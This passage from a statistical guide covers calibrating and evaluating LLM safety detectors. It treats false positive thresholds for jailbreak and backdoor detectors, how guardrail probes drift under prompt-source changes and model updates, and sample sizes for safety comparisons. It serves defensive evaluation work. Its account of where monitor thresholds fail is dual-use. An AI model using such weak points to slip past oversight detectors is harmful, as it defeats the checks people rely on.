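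Software that sets the threshold at the plain sample quantile can add a small bias, which *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) works out. For 200 prompts and a 5 percent limit, this quantile is the eleventh-highest score, and the expected false positive rate is 11/201, or 5.5 percent.

### A threshold that keeps the limit with high confidence

To keep the true rate below the limit with high probability, the analyst has to choose a higher-ranked score. Let α be the limit and $t_\alpha$ the ideal threshold, the score that exactly a share α of all benign prompts reach. The $r$-th highest calibration score is too low only if fewer than $r$ calibration prompts reached $t_\alpha$. Each prompt reaches it with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

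$$P(\text{FPR} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The analyst picks the largest $r$ for which this probability is at most δ, the accepted risk of breaking the limit. For 200 prompts, a 5 percent limit and δ = 0.05, this gives the fifth-highest score, where the risk is 2.6 percent. At the sixth-highest score the risk is 6.2 percent, which exceeds δ. Tong and colleagues propose this rule, and in their simulation it kept the false positive rate within the limit with the intended probability.

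The highest calibration score gives the strictest threshold available. It breaks the limit only if none of the $n$ prompts reached $t_\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the smallest usable calibration set:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Keeping the false positive rate within a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence requires 59 benign prompts, and a 1 percent limit requires 299. The 2016 paper also lists minimums of 45 and 29 but swaps their labels. 45 is the minimum for a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence, and 29 is the minimum for a 10 percent limit at 95 percent confidence. With the ten benign prompts in the invented data, there is a 60 percent chance that the false positive rate at the threshold of 2.9 exceeds 5 percent. The lowest limit that this threshold meets with 95 percent confidence is 26 percent.

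An analyst with fewer than 59 prompts can instead assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, cite a lung cancer data set with only 31 patients in the category whose error rate matters most. They derive a threshold that has no minimum sample size but assumes normally distributed data. For a single normal score, the textbook version is a tolerance limit. With ten benign prompts, it lies 2.91 standard deviations above the benign mean. In the invented data, this puts the threshold at 3.82, which catches one harmful prompt. The limit depends on the upper tail of the benign scores being normal, and ten scores are too few to check that.

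The same formula can limit missed harmful prompts if the categories are reversed. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), on guardrail classifiers, sets one threshold at the lowest score among the known harmful examples, so it misses none of them. The paper limits this guarantee to the observed data set. If those examples were 59 independent draws from the same population as future harmful prompts, the analyst could also be 95 percent confident that the threshold would miss fewer than 5 percent of new ones.

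### The guarantee on average

Conformal methods, which turn scores into decisions with a stated error rate, usually offer a weaker guarantee. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the version for detecting unusual inputs. For each new prompt, the analyst counts how many of the $n$ calibration prompts have scores at least as extreme, adds one and divides by $n+1$. The detector flags the prompt if the result is at most α. A new benign prompt is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among the calibration scores, so the detector flags it with probability at most α.

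With 200 prompts and a 5 percent limit, this rule flags everything above the tenth-highest score. The guarantee is correct, but it holds on average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same point about coverage, which here is the share of benign prompts that pass unflagged. Coverage follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, and the guarantee fixes the mean of that distribution, but an analyst with one calibration set gets a single draw from it.

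This table gives the position of the threshold, counted from the highest benign score, under both guarantees:

| Benign calibration prompts | 5% limit, on average | 5% limit, 95% confidence | 1% limit, on average | 1% limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3rd | 1st | none | none |
| 100 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | none |
| 200 | 10th | 5th | 2nd | none |
| 299 | 15th | 9th | 3rd | 1st |
| 1,000 | 50th | 39th | 10th | 5th |

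Bates and colleagues argue that a company with one expensive calibration set may not be reassured by a method that works on average across companies. But the stricter rule needed for higher confidence detects fewer positives. If scores are normal with d = 1.14, reducing the actual false positive rate from 5 to 2.5 percent lowers the true positive rate from about 31 to 21 percent. A team that recalibrates every week might reasonably accept the average guarantee, because high and low rates would tend to balance out over the year. For a single threshold that stays in place for months, the stricter rule seems worth the lost detections.

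The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. With 1,000 examples, the average rule for a 5 percent limit gives an actual false positive rate between 3.7 and 6.4 percent in 95 percent of calibration sets. For a 1 percent limit, the range is 0.5 to 1.7 percent, which is wide relative to the limit.

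### Are a few dozen examples enough?

A recent test of a backdoor detector seems to contradict these sample sizes. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) score the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 50 clean texts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5 percent. They also tried calibration sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 texts, testing all four sizes on the same 100 items in each random split of the data. Average detection stayed high with a few dozen texts and did not rise steadily with more, so they conclude that a small set is enough in the settings they tested.

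The Beta calculation gives a less comfortable picture of the false positive rate. For the plain quantile, it predicts:

| Clean texts | Threshold, counted from the top | True false positive rate, 95% range | Chance of exceeding 5% | Same chance at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2nd | 1.2% to 24.9% | 74% | 36% |
| 30 | 2nd | 0.8% to 17.2% | 55% | 21% |
| 50 | 3rd | 1.3% to 13.7% | 54% | 8% |
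| 100 | 6th | 2.2% to 11.3% | 62% | 0.6% |

Both results can be true, because the comparison of calibration sizes reports only the true positive rate. The detector has an average AUC of 0.993 on the kinds of question used to train the backdoor and 0.979 on others. When a detector separates attacks from other prompts this well, the threshold can move a lot before the detector misses many attacks. The reported figures are also averages over random splits, so they don't show how much one calibration set differs from the next.

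With a very good detector, a few dozen clean texts can be enough for high average detection, but they can't establish that fewer than 5 percent of clean texts will trigger an alarm. Fifty texts come fairly close, since a threshold at the highest of their scores keeps the 5 percent limit with 92 percent confidence. That threshold would probably lower this detector's detection rate only slightly.

### Calibration prompts from the wrong source

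These guarantees all assume that the calibration prompts and the later benign prompts are independent draws from the same population. Sixty paraphrases of five questions aren't 60 independent draws. The calibration prompts also can't include any used to fit the direction, because fitting lowers the scores of those benign prompts and makes the threshold too low.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens when the population changes. They evaluated four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a simpler text-based one, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak prompts. In one condition, they set the threshold for a 5 percent false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. In the other, they used about 1,000 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. They then measured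 the false positive rate on 500 other ToxicChat prompts. The results for MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious examples, were:

| Chat model | False positive rate, threshold from Dolly | False positive rate, threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks detected, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
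| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

Chance does not explain the false positive rates in the Dolly column. Allowing for both the 200 calibration prompts and the 500 test prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a threshold set for a 5 percent false positive rate should produce a rate above about 9 percent only one time in twenty. They also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples the same size as the Dolly sample, and the false positive rate was still lower than with Dolly. On held-out Dolly prompts, the rate for Llama-2 stayed close to 5 percent, so testing on more prompts from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

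The wrong calibration set also made detection look better. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5 percent of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of real users' benign prompts. When thresholds were set on ToxicChat for a 1 percent limit, measured false positive rates ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 percent, about the variation expected from samples of this size. With these thresholds, no internal detector caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks, averaged over the twelve families. MTK on Llama-3 caught 17.4 percent, despite an average AUC of 0.962.

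Small errors in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate for particular attacks. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11 to 100 percent as the measured false positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent. A threshold set for a 5 percent false positive rate on 200 calibration prompts could produce either false positive rate by chance, so the detection rate at that threshold may be almost arbitrary.

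Changing the model can cause the same problem even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds for a 1 percent false positive rate and then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, because an update that raises all the scores equally does not change their order.

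Shire and Kim report nine comparisons in which they reset the threshold using the updated model's scores on benign prompts. The reset brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. They note that the guarantee of Tong and colleagues could apply to such a reset if the prompts came from the same population as the deployed system's traffic. Shire and Kim's reset lacks that guarantee because it uses the plain quantile.

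Some methods can adjust for a known change in the population. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses high-confidence limits to choose the instructions given to a language model. It normally requires validation data from the same population as later use, but an extension allows the mix of inputs to change if the analyst has unlabelled inputs from the new population and the distribution of losses for any given input stays the same. The extension would not cover a model update that changes the scores themselves.

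### Checking each category of benign prompt

When the overall false positive rate is 5 percent, the rates for different kinds of benign prompt can still differ widely. Suppose the 200 calibration prompts are 150 everyday requests and 50 questions about computer security, and the threshold flags 2 of the everyday requests (1.3 percent) and 8 of the security questions (16 percent). If both kinds of prompt had the same score distribution, eight or more of the ten flags would fall on security questions only about 3 times in 10,000.

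The overall rate therefore holds only for this mix. If 60 percent of the benign prompts in actual use were security questions, the detector would flag about 10 percent of benign prompts, even though its scores for each kind of prompt had not changed. Such differences between kinds of prompt are realistic, since the DeBERTa detector in *PIDS-Bench* flagged hard benign prompts far more often than ordinary ones.

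A single threshold can keep the false positive rate within the limit for both kinds of prompt if the analyst calibrates on each separately and uses the higher of the two thresholds. The analyst then needs 59 prompts of each kind for a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, so the 50 security questions are nine too few. The higher threshold will also miss more harmful prompts. Separate thresholds would avoid some of those misses, but the system would have to recognise a security question before deciding whether to flag it.

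The check covers only the categories in the calibration set. An analyst who leaves out security questions can't detect a high false positive rate on them from the rate for everyday requests. A few hundred hand-labelled prompts from actual use can reveal a missing category and provide calibration scores for it.

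## What a small batch of prompts can and cannot show

A false positive limit of 5 percent needed at least 59 benign prompts. Comparing two categories has no fixed minimum, because the number of prompts needed depends on the size of the difference and how precisely the analyst wants to measure it. The analyst can calculate both numbers before running any prompts.

### Precision and power

With $n$ prompts in each category and a d near 0.5, the large-sample formula for the standard error of d gives a 95 percent interval that extends about $2.8/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the estimate. Halving the interval's width therefore takes four times as many prompts.

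Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference (here, p < 0.05 in a two-sided t test) when the true effect has a given size.

| Prompts per category | 95% half-width for d near 0.5 | Smallest observed d that is significant | True d that gives 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
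| 400 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

For 80 percent power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The significance threshold is at 1.96 standard errors, and the effect has to be another 0.84 beyond it for 80 percent of results to pass the threshold. With $n$ prompts per group, the standard error of d is roughly $\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives about $16/d^2$. MRC CBU's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* adds 2 to this as a rule of thumb. The more exact table in Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) lists 26 per group for a d of 0.8, 64 for 0.5 and 393 for 0.2.

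With ten prompts per category, a comparison would reach significance less than one time in five if the true d were 0.5. Even if the true d were the 1.14 measured in the invented data, a repeat with twenty new prompts would fail to reach significance about one time in three.

Detecting a difference between categories takes fewer prompts than estimating its size. With 64 prompts per category and an observed d of 0.5, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85, so the true effect could still be below the threshold for "small" or above the one for "large". Estimating d to within 0.2 takes about 200 prompts per category.

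The same formula works for refusal rates, with Cohen's h in place of d. For refusal rates of 60 and 80 percent, h is 0.44, and detecting the difference with 80 percent power takes about 80 prompts per category.

### Why significant effects are too large

With ten prompts per category, an observed d must exceed about 0.94 to be significant. If the true d is 0.3, any significant result in the right direction overstates it at least threefold. The average significant d would be about 1.2, four times the true value. Only one batch in ten would reach significance, and about one in twenty of those would have the wrong sign.

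A statistically significant result can exaggerate the true effect or have the wrong sign. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. It finds that, for normally distributed estimates, significant results are too large by an average factor of only 1.12 at 80 percent power, but that the exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 percent. For a true d of 0.3, the factor is about 2.7 with 20 prompts per category, 1.8 with 50 and 1.3 with 100.

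Large samples can also have this problem. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time.

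The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study. Using the observed d would be circular, and Gelman and Carlin warn that preliminary estimates are usually too large. If a team treats the d of 1.14 from the invented data as a pilot result, the rule of thumb suggests 15 prompts per category. With that many prompts, the main study has only 26 percent power if the true d is 0.5. There may be no outside evidence for a new safety metric, so it makes sense to try several values of d, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

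Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, recommends these calculations to others but says he would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this reluctance after the forceful recommendation in the 2014 paper. But Gelman's reason is a good one, because the exaggeration comes from keeping only the significant results. An analyst who reports d and its interval whatever the p-value avoids that exaggeration, and Hedges' correction removes the small remaining bias of about 4 percent.

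### When no prompt fails

Safety reports often say that a model produced no harmful replies in a test. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time is a one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no prompt in a batch leads to a harmful reply, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 26 percent after 10 prompts, 14 percent after 20, 5.8 percent after 50 and 3.0 percent after 100. A team would need 2,995 prompts without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one prompt in a thousand leads to a harmful reply.

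Collecting more replies to the same prompts doesn't tighten the bound on how many prompts are risky. If a model answers ten prompts safely a hundred times each, the analyst has learned a lot about those ten prompts. But the model could still regularly give harmful answers to up to 26 percent of similar prompts, because the test sampled only ten.

Small categories inside a larger test have the same limitation. *The Instability of Safety* sorts 876 harmful prompts into 12 categories and calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the same label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable, and the paper suggests that safety training probably gives clear guidance on this subject. With only 15 prompts, however, the true share of unstable self-harm prompts could be as high as 18 percent.

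### Many small categories

Ten categories make 45 pairs. If the categories don't actually differ and the analyst tests every pair at the 5 percent level, an average of 2.25 pairs will still look significantly different. These false alarms tend to occur in the same study, since one category with an unusually high mean affects nine comparisons. About 63 percent of such studies would have at least one false alarm.

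The largest gap between categories is also inflated, by the same selection effect as keeping the best of 48 layers. If ten categories were identical and each had ten prompts, the highest and lowest category means would still differ by about 0.97 standard deviations on average, enough to look significant if the analyst tested only that pair. With 100 prompts per category, the average difference would be 0.31 standard deviations.

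Real safety tests can have even smaller categories. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Comparing every category with every other would involve 153 pairs. If the score were continuous and the categories did not truly differ, the largest gap between category means would still average about 1.6 standard deviations. A category with no failures in five prompts has an upper bound of 45 percent on its failure rate.

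Because the self-harm prompts were the most stable of the 12 categories in *The Instability of Safety*, their result is probably partly due to luck. None of them were unstable, compared with six of the 30 misinformation prompts (20 percent). If the two categories were equally stable, all six unstable prompts would be misinformation prompts about 7 percent of the time, and choosing the most extreme category for the comparison makes such a gap more likely. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89 percent were unstable, a difference too large for any correction for multiple comparisons to make doubtful.

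The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. **Holm's procedure** gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5 percent.

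**False discovery rate** procedures allow some false alarms but limit their expected share among the reported differences. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and reports the differences with the $k$ smallest p-values. The proof that this limits the expected share assumes independent tests or a certain kind of positive dependence. Pairs that share categories don't quite satisfy this assumption, but the procedure usually still controls false alarms well.

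Given five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.40, Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and the false discovery rate procedure four. Holm suits a claim that a particular category is worse, since even one false claim would be a serious error. For a first screening of categories for further testing, the false discovery rate is a better fit.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. Cohen recommends a significance level of 0.01 for each test in a study with several hypotheses, which raises the number of prompts needed to detect a d of 0.5 from 64 to 95 per category. A Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs raises it to about 137. Choosing a smaller set of comparisons in advance reduces the number of prompts needed. For example, comparing each of nine harmful categories with one benign category takes 9 tests instead of 45.

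None of these corrections reduces the inflated gaps. A hierarchical model does, by treating the categories' true means as draws from a common distribution and pulling each observed mean towards the overall one:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{x} + B\,(\bar{x}_c - \bar{x}), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the overall mean, $\bar{x}_c$ the observed mean of category $c$, $\sigma^2$ the variance among prompts in a category, and $\tau^2$ the variance among the true category means. Suppose scores within a category have a standard deviation of 0.9 and each category has ten prompts. Sampling alone then gives the category means a variance of 0.081. If their observed variance is 0.162, half of it is probably noise, and $B$ is 0.5. A category observed at 0.8 above the overall mean would be estimated at 0.4 above it. With 100 prompts per category and the same $\tau^2$, $B$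 would be 0.91.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the NIST guidance, applies models of this family to benchmark results. The method works best with many comparable categories. It can pull the estimate for a truly exceptional category, as copyright seems to be, too far towards the others, and two or three categories provide too little information to estimate $\tau^2$.

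### More prompts or more generations

An analyst who can afford 100 replies could send 100 prompts once or ten prompts ten times. With $K$ replies to each of $n$ prompts and the total $T = nK$ fixed, Miller's earlier formula, with between-prompt variance $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ and within-prompt variance $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{K\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{T}$$

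This is smallest when $K$ is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic, assuming extra prompts are available and free.

Miller works through a case in which some prompts almost always get a score of 1, others almost never, and every probability in between is equally common. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance 1/6. For a refusal rate based on 100 replies, this gives:

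| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.100 |

In practice, someone has to write and check each new prompt. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and one judged reply costs $c_r$, the best number of replies per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}}$$

In Miller's case, a prompt that costs 50 times as much as a reply would justify ten replies per prompt. When no more prompts are available, the remaining budget should go to more replies per prompt, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) points out for test scenarios.

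Matched pairs also make extra replies more useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from sampling the answers. Pairing can remove much of the data noise, so prediction noise makes up more of what remains. In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 questions, and raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80 percent power from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired differences, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8.) Ten times as many questions with one answer each would reduce it to about 4.1 points.

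*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three replies per prompt. With its small Llama model, the majority label of three replies matched the majority label of all 20 for 95.1 percent of prompts, while a single reply matched it for 92.5 percent. These figures pool several temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When replies were compared only with others at the same temperature, agreement for a single reply ranged from 98.7 percent at temperature 0 to 90.3 percent at 1.0.

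These results matter for labelling individual prompts. Single replies err in both directions, and their average is an unbiased estimate of how often the model refuses, so the results don't mean that a refusal rate based on single replies is 7.5 points off. Majority labels can be much worse for estimating rates. If every prompt in a category got a harmful reply 30 percent of the time, majority voting would usually record no failures.

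Broadwater gives a different reason for repeating prompts, which is that users send the same or similar ones repeatedly. Models with comparable scores on three replies per prompt had substantially different failure rates when he sampled many more. The three-reply test used only temperature 0, while the larger one also used 0.5 and 0.8, so temperature may account for some of the change. Broadwater also warns that replies may be correlated, which would make intervals that assume independence too narrow.

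Sometimes the main source of error is the judge models, not the prompts or replies. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses to 36 safety prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Having the same judge rate the same response again could remove less than 0.5 percent of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings of the judge's instructions gave a standard error 49 percent lower than using one judge and one wording, but required nine times as many ratings. Using the same three judges with five wordings and eight repetitions lowered the standard error by only another 5 percent, and required 120 times as many ratings as one judge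 with one wording.

Messing also tested repetition on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation guided by a pilot study.

Judges probably account for a smaller share of the error in a gap between categories than in an average rating. A judge who is equally strict with harmful and benign prompts shifts both means by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the difference. If the judge is stricter with one category, the difference is biased, and having the same judge score more prompts won't remove the bias.

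### Design error

Apart from the discussion of judges, this section has so far covered sampling error, which shrinks as the batch grows. Design error comes from the choice of prompts or the way the categories differ, and a larger batch does not reduce it.

Suppose the harmful prompts are on average 50 words longer than the benign ones, and the score rises by 0.02 per word regardless of content. Length alone then produces a gap of 1.00, the same as in the invented data. With 1,000 prompts per category and the same spread, the interval would be about 0.92 to 1.08. That interval would be accurate for the difference between these two sets of prompts, but none of the difference would be due to harmfulness.

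Surface features matter in real evaluations. In *The Instability of Safety*, a simple classifier using features such as word count, average word length and the number of sensitive terms predicted unstable prompts with an AUC of 0.73. Prompts with several sentences tended to be less stable. The prompts came without labels, so the paper assigned categories afterwards by keyword search, and 292 prompts matched none of the specific categories. The "hacking" prompts are therefore those that contain certain words, and any difference between them and other categories may be partly due to wording.

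Calculating the AUC for word count alone is a quick way to check whether prompt length could explain the result. If length separates the categories as well as the safety metric does, the metric may be measuring length. Including length in a regression helps only if the categories overlap in length, with some harmful prompts as short as typical benign ones. If every harmful prompt is longer than every benign one, no analysis can separate the effect of length from the effect of harmful intent, and the analyst has to write new prompts. The best design has short and long prompts in both categories, or matched pairs that differ in little except harmful intent.

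Unrepresentative prompts, such as benchmark prompts that differ from real queries, are harder to detect because doing so requires evidence from outside the batch. Adding a second batch from a different source is a better test than doubling the size of the first.

### What small batches are good for

A small batch of prompts is enough to detect a large effect. If the true d is 2, six prompts per category give more than 80 percent power, and ten give about 99 percent. An analyst who would act only on a difference of that size has little reason to collect hundreds of prompts.

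A small batch can also disprove a general claim, since one confirmed harmful reply shows that a model doesn't always refuse. If 10 percent of prompts of some kind produce harmful replies, ten prompts will reveal at least one failure 65 percent of the time, and thirty will 96 percent of the time. Repeating prompts makes sense here because an attacker can do it too. In *The Instability of Safety*, among 454 combinations of prompt and model in which at least one of the 20 replies complied, the median expected number of attempts before the first such reply was two. The prompts need not be representative for this purpose, and a red team, whose job is to provoke failures, picks the ones most likely to work.

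A small batch can also serve as a pilot study, provided the analyst uses its variances, and not its effect size, to plan the main study. In the invented data, the pooled standard deviation is 0.876, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.66 to 1.30. To detect a raw gap of 0.5 with 80 percent power, a main study would need about 49 prompts per category at the estimated standard deviation and about 107 at the upper end of the interval. A pilot with several replies per prompt and more than one judge also provides the variances needed to decide how to divide the budget. Messing found that a pilot one-eighth the size of a full run led to the same qualitative advice, but adds that the advice depends on which judges and prompts the pilot includes.

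Matched pairs require fewer prompts when the scores within pairs are strongly correlated. To detect a d of 0.5, an independent design needs 64 prompts in each category, or 128 in total. A paired design has the same power with 15 pairs, or 30 prompts, if the correlation is 0.8. It needs 34 pairs at a correlation of 0.5 and about 65 at zero, so a team that expects to use fewer prompts should first check the correlation in a few pairs.

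## Writing up the comparison, with a published study as the test case

In a paper, a d of 2.5 from a direction fitted to pure noise looks the same as a d of 2.5 on new prompts. Readers can tell them apart only if the paper reports the sample, the spread and every choice the analyst made using the data. Many papers about language models leave most of this out.

### How evaluations report uncertainty

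*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that ran a test may be lower, because the 16 percent includes articles that gave only uncertainty estimates.

The articles date from 2018 to 2024 and don't include AI companies' own reports, so current practice may differ. The coding was also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

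Company charts now include error bars more often, but many don't explain what the bars show. Arawjo (2026) gives several examples in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Scale AI, a data company, printed means plus or minus an unexplained number. Anthropic described some bars as bootstrapped "within problems" without specifying whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. The only clearly labelled 95 percent intervals he found were from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He gathered these examples from charts he happened to see and did not conduct a survey.

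The label on an error bar matters because a bar extending one standard error either side of the estimate covers the true value only about 68 percent of the time, even with many prompts. Overlap is a poor test of a difference whether the bars show standard errors or 95 percent intervals. If the standard errors are equal, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when two one-standard-error bars just touch and about 0.006 when two 95 percent intervals do.

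The invented data show how both kinds of error bar can mislead. Bars of one standard error end at 1.66 for the benign prompts and start at 2.11 for the harmful ones, so the two categories look clearly separated. The 95 percent intervals, 0.81 to 1.99 and 1.74 to 3.06, overlap, so the categories look no different, although the t test gives p = 0.02. Plotting the difference between the categories with its interval of 0.18 to 1.82 avoids both misreadings.

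Arawjo wants 95 percent intervals as the default. The conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) also accepts bars of one standard error if authors label them as such. Under the checklist, authors should also state how they calculated the bars and which source of variation the bars reflect. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives most of this information in one line, reporting 95 percent bootstrap intervals over problems with 5,000 resamples. The only missing detail is the type of bootstrap interval. Ninety-five percent intervals seem the better default, but a labelled standard error is more useful than an unlabelled interval.

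### A scanner scored on its own prompts

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS, a tool that checks whether a downloaded language model still has its safety training. The paper reports much more than most do. It gives an interval for every score and cross-validates the thresholds, so readers can find problems that the scores alone would hide.

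AMS uses 16 matched pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override a model's instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. One pair contains a question about how to build an explosive device at home and a question about how to build a birdhouse there. For each layer between 40 and 80 percent of the model's depth, the tool fits a difference-of-means direction and calculates Cohen's d along it. It keeps the layer with the largest d.

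The score is therefore measured on the same pairs used to choose both the direction and the layer. A model passes if its d is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0. A scan uses the lowest of the three concepts' scores, but most of the paper's analysis is about harmful content.

The paper writes a d of 4 as "4σ", which readers may take to mean four standard errors. With 16 independent prompts in each category, it would be about 11 standard errors. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), which announced the tool, adds to the confusion by describing separations of 4 to 8σ as "high statistical confidence", though an effect size doesn't measure confidence. By the √(2p/n) formula, noise in 50 equally active dimensions would give a d of about 2.5 with 16 prompts per category, enough to change a result from critical to warning.

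Noise was probably weaker than that in at least some of these models. Two Llama base models, which have had no instruction tuning, score only 0.69 and 0.48. If overfitting adds a similar amount to the other Llama models, it can't account for their scores of 4 to 8.

### How well the pass mark holds up

Messenger tested 14 models: seven instruction-tuned models, two base models, and five versions that other developers had modified to weaken their safety training. He resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times for each model and concept, which gave 42 intervals. Their median width is 3.36, almost as large as the pass mark. Of the 42 intervals, 26 contain the pass mark and 14 contain the critical mark of 2.0.

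The exact pass mark depends heavily on one model. According to the tool's documentation on PyPI's *AMS* page, a pass mark of 3.5 lets all instruction-tuned models pass while giving a warning to modified models that score 3.3. That figure comes from a modified Llama model, which scores 3.33 with an interval of 1.82 to 5.27. A different set of 16 pairs could easily have put its score above the pass mark.

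Messenger cross-validated the marks by leaving out one model at a time, and ten of the 14 models received the level that their category implied. The pass mark ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, depending on which model he left out. A modified Gemma model scores 4.54 and an unmodified Llama model scores 4.55, both within that range.

The fixed thresholds classify 11 of the 14 models correctly, compared with 10 under cross-validation. But 14 models are too few to estimate accuracy well. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 14 is 45 to 88 percent, and it assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful because nine of the models belong to the Llama family.

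A chart in the paper shows 100 percent correct classification for any pass mark from 3.5 to 4.5. Messenger warns that this measures fit to the calibration models, not performance on new ones. The 100 percent result also conflicts with his main table. Two modified models score above 4.5 and the instruction-tuned Mistral model scores 1.39, so any pass mark in that range misclassifies all three and gets at most 11 of the 14 models right. The chart may show an earlier set of models.

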